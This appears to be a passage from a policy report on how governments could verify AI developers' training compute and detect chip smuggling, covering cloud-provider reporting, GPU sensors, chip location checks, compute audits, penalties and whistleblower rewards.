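The strongest evidence comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. Ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns, so they can't show how common evasion is among everyone else.

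Danish employers, banks and pension funds report about 95 percent of personal income directly to the tax authority. This is third-party reporting. Taxpayers declare the rest themselves, including most earnings from self-employment. The auditors found that people had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and roughly 40 percent of the income they declared themselves. Together:

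0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.3%

Danes therefore evaded little tax overall, although they hid a lot of the income that nobody else reported. The next year, officials sent letters warning randomly chosen people that they might be audited. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed the amounts declared for income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

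The 0.3 percent figure is probably too low, because an audit may miss cash wages that neither the employer nor the worker records. But American figures show a similar gap. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites a study by the US tax authority that put evasion at 56 percent where there was little or no outside reporting and below 5 percent where there was a lot.

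An employer and an employee could agree to report a lower salary and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain why this rarely works in a large firm. The firm needs accurate payroll records to run its business, and many people see them. Any of those people might reveal the truth after a quarrel, by accident or for a reward. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* such people:

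chance that the secret comes out = 1 − 0.99^n

That is 5 percent for five people, 63 percent for 100 and over 99 percent for 500. A large firm therefore has good reason to report honestly even if audits are rare and penalties are low.

A leading AI developer is a large firm in this sense. Its engineers log each training run, its finance staff see what the run cost, and another company often bills it for the chips. A front company that smuggles chips may have only three people who know the truth. Third-party reporting should therefore work much better against false training totals than against smuggling.

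Third-party checking works less well when the third party sees only part of the calculation. In Ecuador, the tax authority told firms that records from third parties showed more revenue than they had declared. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, cited by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, found that the firms then declared the extra revenue but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar, so they paid little more tax. A developer could do something similar with compute. An outside record may prove how many hours it used its chips, but it can still say that most of those hours went to another model or to serving customers.

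### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from companies that have their own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules as banks help enforce rules on money laundering. A provider would identify any customer that rents enough chips to train a leading model, record what the customer uses, and report large training runs to the government. It could also withhold the chips until the customer proves it has notified the authorities.

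The customer's bill is the most reliable record. It lists the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours, and the customer can hardly falsify it. The provider can use it to work out the most compute the customer could have used. An H100 at top speed takes about 28 million hours to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or about 14 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer that rented fewer than 14 million H100-hours therefore can't have crossed the threshold on those chips alone.

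For larger customers, the bill gives only a rough estimate of the compute used. If Meta had rented the chips for Llama 3.1 405B, the bill would have allowed for almost three times as much compute as the run probably used. For a closer estimate, the provider needs to know how busy the chips were. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect this data to improve their service.

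The same readings can help a provider distinguish training from other work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, makes them exchange data in regular patterns and sends little to the internet. In one set of experiments, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. But Heim and colleagues note that researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre.

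Even with a 5 percent error rate, most flags would be false if few jobs were reportable. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are training runs it should report, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the other jobs. It would correctly flag nine or ten runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest having customers declare what they are doing and using the software to decide which declarations need a closer look.

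A provider normally can't inspect a customer's code or data. It may see that a customer is training something but not whether the job continues an earlier model, in which case the compute for both counts toward the legal threshold. It also can't see what the customer does at other providers, so Heim and colleagues want all providers to report in a standard format that lets someone add up the parts of a run split across providers.

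The bigger gap is that some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would give the same duties to a company's own data-centre division, so the company couldn't avoid them by calling its compute use internal. But the developer would then supply both figures. The division's staff and records would still make a false total harder to hide, especially if the staff could safely report it.

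Outside sensors might provide a second record. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says outsiders can check the amount of compute and its allocation now or soon, partly because compute is measurable and few companies have much of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one method, which measures the electric current an AI chip draws. Software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a finished model, then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the chip was training.

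The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with that error rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Someone independent would therefore have to supervise the recording.

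In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that advances in training across many small sites weaken checks that rely on spotting large sites. Rahman recommends adding chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

The United States has never put the cloud-reporting plan fully into practice. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The proposal didn't cover American customers, though Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record the largest of them too. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports. The November 2026 rule on rented chips gives data-centre owners a strong reason to find out whether large customers have Chinese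 parent companies. But the rule is about who rents the chips, and it doesn't help California check whether a model passed 10^26 operations.

### Finding a chip after the sale

Export controls depend on where a chip is and who uses it, so a bill from the original seller isn't enough to show compliance. One proposed solution is to build location verification into chips.

In a typical design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which shows which chip is answering, and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so:

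maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, or it could be next door with a slow connection. The system therefore needs servers close to wherever the chips are supposed to be, because only a quick answer can prove that a chip is nearby.

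A location check can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it over the internet. If a chip doesn't respond at all, it may be in China, in storage or broken, so the rule has to specify what the owner must do then.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips and make exporters report signs of diversion. It was still a bill in May 2026, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can help data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. An honest owner might use it to satisfy a regulator, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. Nvidia told Gerut that it doesn't service or support diverted systems, which makes them less useful to buyers.

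A register of resales would record who is responsible for each chip. It would work best if both the buyer and the seller had to report each sale. In Chile, Pomeranz found that random audit threats had much less effect on sales that both sides already reported for value-added tax, which suggests there was less evasion to correct. A smuggler and a buyer could still agree to report nothing, but then the last registered owner would have to explain where the chip went.

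Inspectors could use the register to choose which chips to examine. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly had replica servers on display, so counting boxes is not enough. An inspector who picks serial numbers at random and makes each chip sign a message would discover a replica. Suppose a tenth of a site's chips are missing. The chance that a check of 30 random chips finds at least one gap is:

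1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The result is almost the same for a site with 1,000 chips as for one with 100,000. The harder part is having inspectors who can reach the site at short notice and a host government that will let them in.

### Auditing a developer's compute

An auditor inside the company can see things a cloud provider can't, such as what each job was for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes this kind of auditing in detail. Its purpose there is to verify that companies slow down AI development by moving compute away from making models more capable, but a regulator could use many of the same records to check total training compute.

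The company would log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and who started the job or which account it served. For research jobs, the log would also point to the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model was used and whether the results feed back into training. Staff and AI software would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers, safety research and work that makes models more capable.

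The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The totals would come with an error estimate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is a target for a system nobody has built, and Dean and Larsen, who published quickly, say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

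Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to check both that the compute it can see went where the company says and that the company has no other compute. Accurate logs cover only the first check. The second requires records from chip makers, cloud providers and landlords, which is one reason Lifland would like governments to support the audits.

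Companies already do some of this accounting for investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's filing for a share offering breaks down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Most of the money went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Companies can be liable to investors for false statements in such filings. Dean and Larsen would first put the compute figures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability.

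Company-wide totals are too imprecise to enforce a threshold. An error of 6 percent on the same $8.9 billion bill is $534 million, enough to pay for three runs of 10^26 FLOP at the $160 million each assumed earlier. An auditor therefore has to trace the jobs behind one model and add up their compute under the law's counting rules. Without a common standard for doing this, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns that unclear methods create loopholes and proposes seven principles for standards that different companies and countries could apply in the same way.

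Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59 percent. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, in which they randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

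AI auditing partly resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI paid for. The company under investigation therefore met a large part of the cost, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong. Stan also reports that California has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Certification can exclude unqualified auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat became honest only when the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

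According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 trusts companies to disclose their risks and practices but also empowers government bodies to verify those disclosures. The Danish results suggest that verification matters most, and California still has no source for training compute figures other than the developer.

### What a cheat can expect to lose

Detection matters only if someone acts on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, is growing. Congress has given it an extra $44 million to combat illicit technology exports, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year. Gerut reports that the request would double the workforce devoted to export controls. The Bureau also has provisions to hire officers in Taiwan and Finland.

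Its penalties have grown too. The Bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling chip technology to China in the twelve months to May 2026. More than half came from Applied Materials, which illegally shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary and faced a penalty of $252 million, twice the value of the goods. But the year's total was only about a sixth of the $2.5 billion of servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. Investigations also take years, according to a defence lawyer Gerut interviewed, so many of today's smugglers won't face charges for a long time.

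A simple calculation shows whether a penalty of that size would deter a smuggler. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose someone diverts $100 million of chips, has no other expenses and keeps the resale premium even if caught. Suppose also that the penalty is twice the value of the chips, the same multiple as in the Applied Materials case, and that the chance of being caught is 25 percent, which is Epoch AI's central guess for the share of smuggling that the known cases represent. The two premiums come from the deals for which Epoch AI has both prices.

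| | Resale premium of 28 percent | Resale premium of 106 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | $28 million | $106 million |
| Expected penalty | $50 million | $50 million |
| Average result | Loses $22 million | Gains $56 million |
| Chance of being caught that would remove the profit | 14 percent | 53 percent |

The 25 percent chance of a penalty is probably an overestimate, because many known cases haven't led to one. The calculation also assumes the smuggler can pay. A front company with $5 million can lose at most $5 million, which lowers its expected penalty to $1.25 million. Large fines therefore deter mainly established companies, which have money to lose and can refuse suspicious orders. The people behind a front company have more to fear from prison, and from losing the chips before buyers pay for them.

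California's penalty for large frontier developers would fail the same test. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so if hiding a training run saved a developer $10 million a year in compliance costs, the state would have to prove more than ten violations to make hiding it a loss, even if it was certain to find out. In the EU, a company with $1 billion of turnover could be fined $30 million, so a one-in-three chance of being caught would be enough to offset the same saving. A developer may fear scandal or lawsuits more than the fine, but legislators can't control how damaging a scandal would be.

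### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Someone inside the company can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than an inspector can. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. SB 53 probably doesn't protect an accountant who notices that the chip bill doesn't match the declared compute total, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government.

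SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward, and protection doesn't make up for a lost career. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, proposed similar rewards for reporting export control violations. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, which might persuade even a well-paid member of a smuggling ring to talk.

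The same percentages would give people little incentive to report violations of compute thresholds in California. At 30 percent, the reward on a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. To offer a stronger incentive, the state would have to raise its fines or pay a fixed sum instead. Rewards can also attract false or trivial reports, which officials then have to investigate.

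### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Any outside check gives someone information that the developer or its customers would rather keep private. Heim and colleagues reply that the providers' new duties would apply only to a few companies renting huge amounts of compute, not to ordinary cloud customers. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR mainly protect personal data and put fewer limits on data about companies. The early checks would also use bills and readings that providers already have, so providers would not need to read customers' files.

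That reply is weaker for an audit of the whole company. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would include transcripts of people's conversations with a model, except where the developer has agreed not to keep them. An auditor checking a model's total training compute wouldn't need most of those transcripts, so a threshold law could require much less.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from chips could reveal something about a customer's work. Several of the largest cloud providers also build AI models, so a developer may be handing that information to a competitor. A provider could keep the detailed records itself and give the government only a total, unless officials had grounds to ask for more. It could also keep the records from its own AI staff, though the customer would have to trust it to do so. "Confidential computing"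 may eventually make it possible to verify facts about a job without exposing the code or data, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues thought it needed more development before it could be used to verify training in detail.

Location checks also raise a security objection. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip, and Nvidia has argued that building a "kill switch" into chips would make them vulnerable to hackers. A chip can respond to a location request without a kill switch, so legislators could require location checks alone. Foreign customers may still dislike buying chips that respond to requests from an American server, and some could choose Chinese chips instead.

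The cost of checking depends mostly on how many people it covers. American banks file about 20 million cash reports a year because the threshold is so low. Very few customers could use 14 million H100-hours, which would cost $28 million at $2 an hour, so a provider could have someone examine each one by hand. Heim and colleagues see a larger commercial risk in the United States acting alone, because customers who dislike American checks could move to providers in countries without them. They conclude that other governments will need to adopt the checks too, which would take much longer than writing an American rule.
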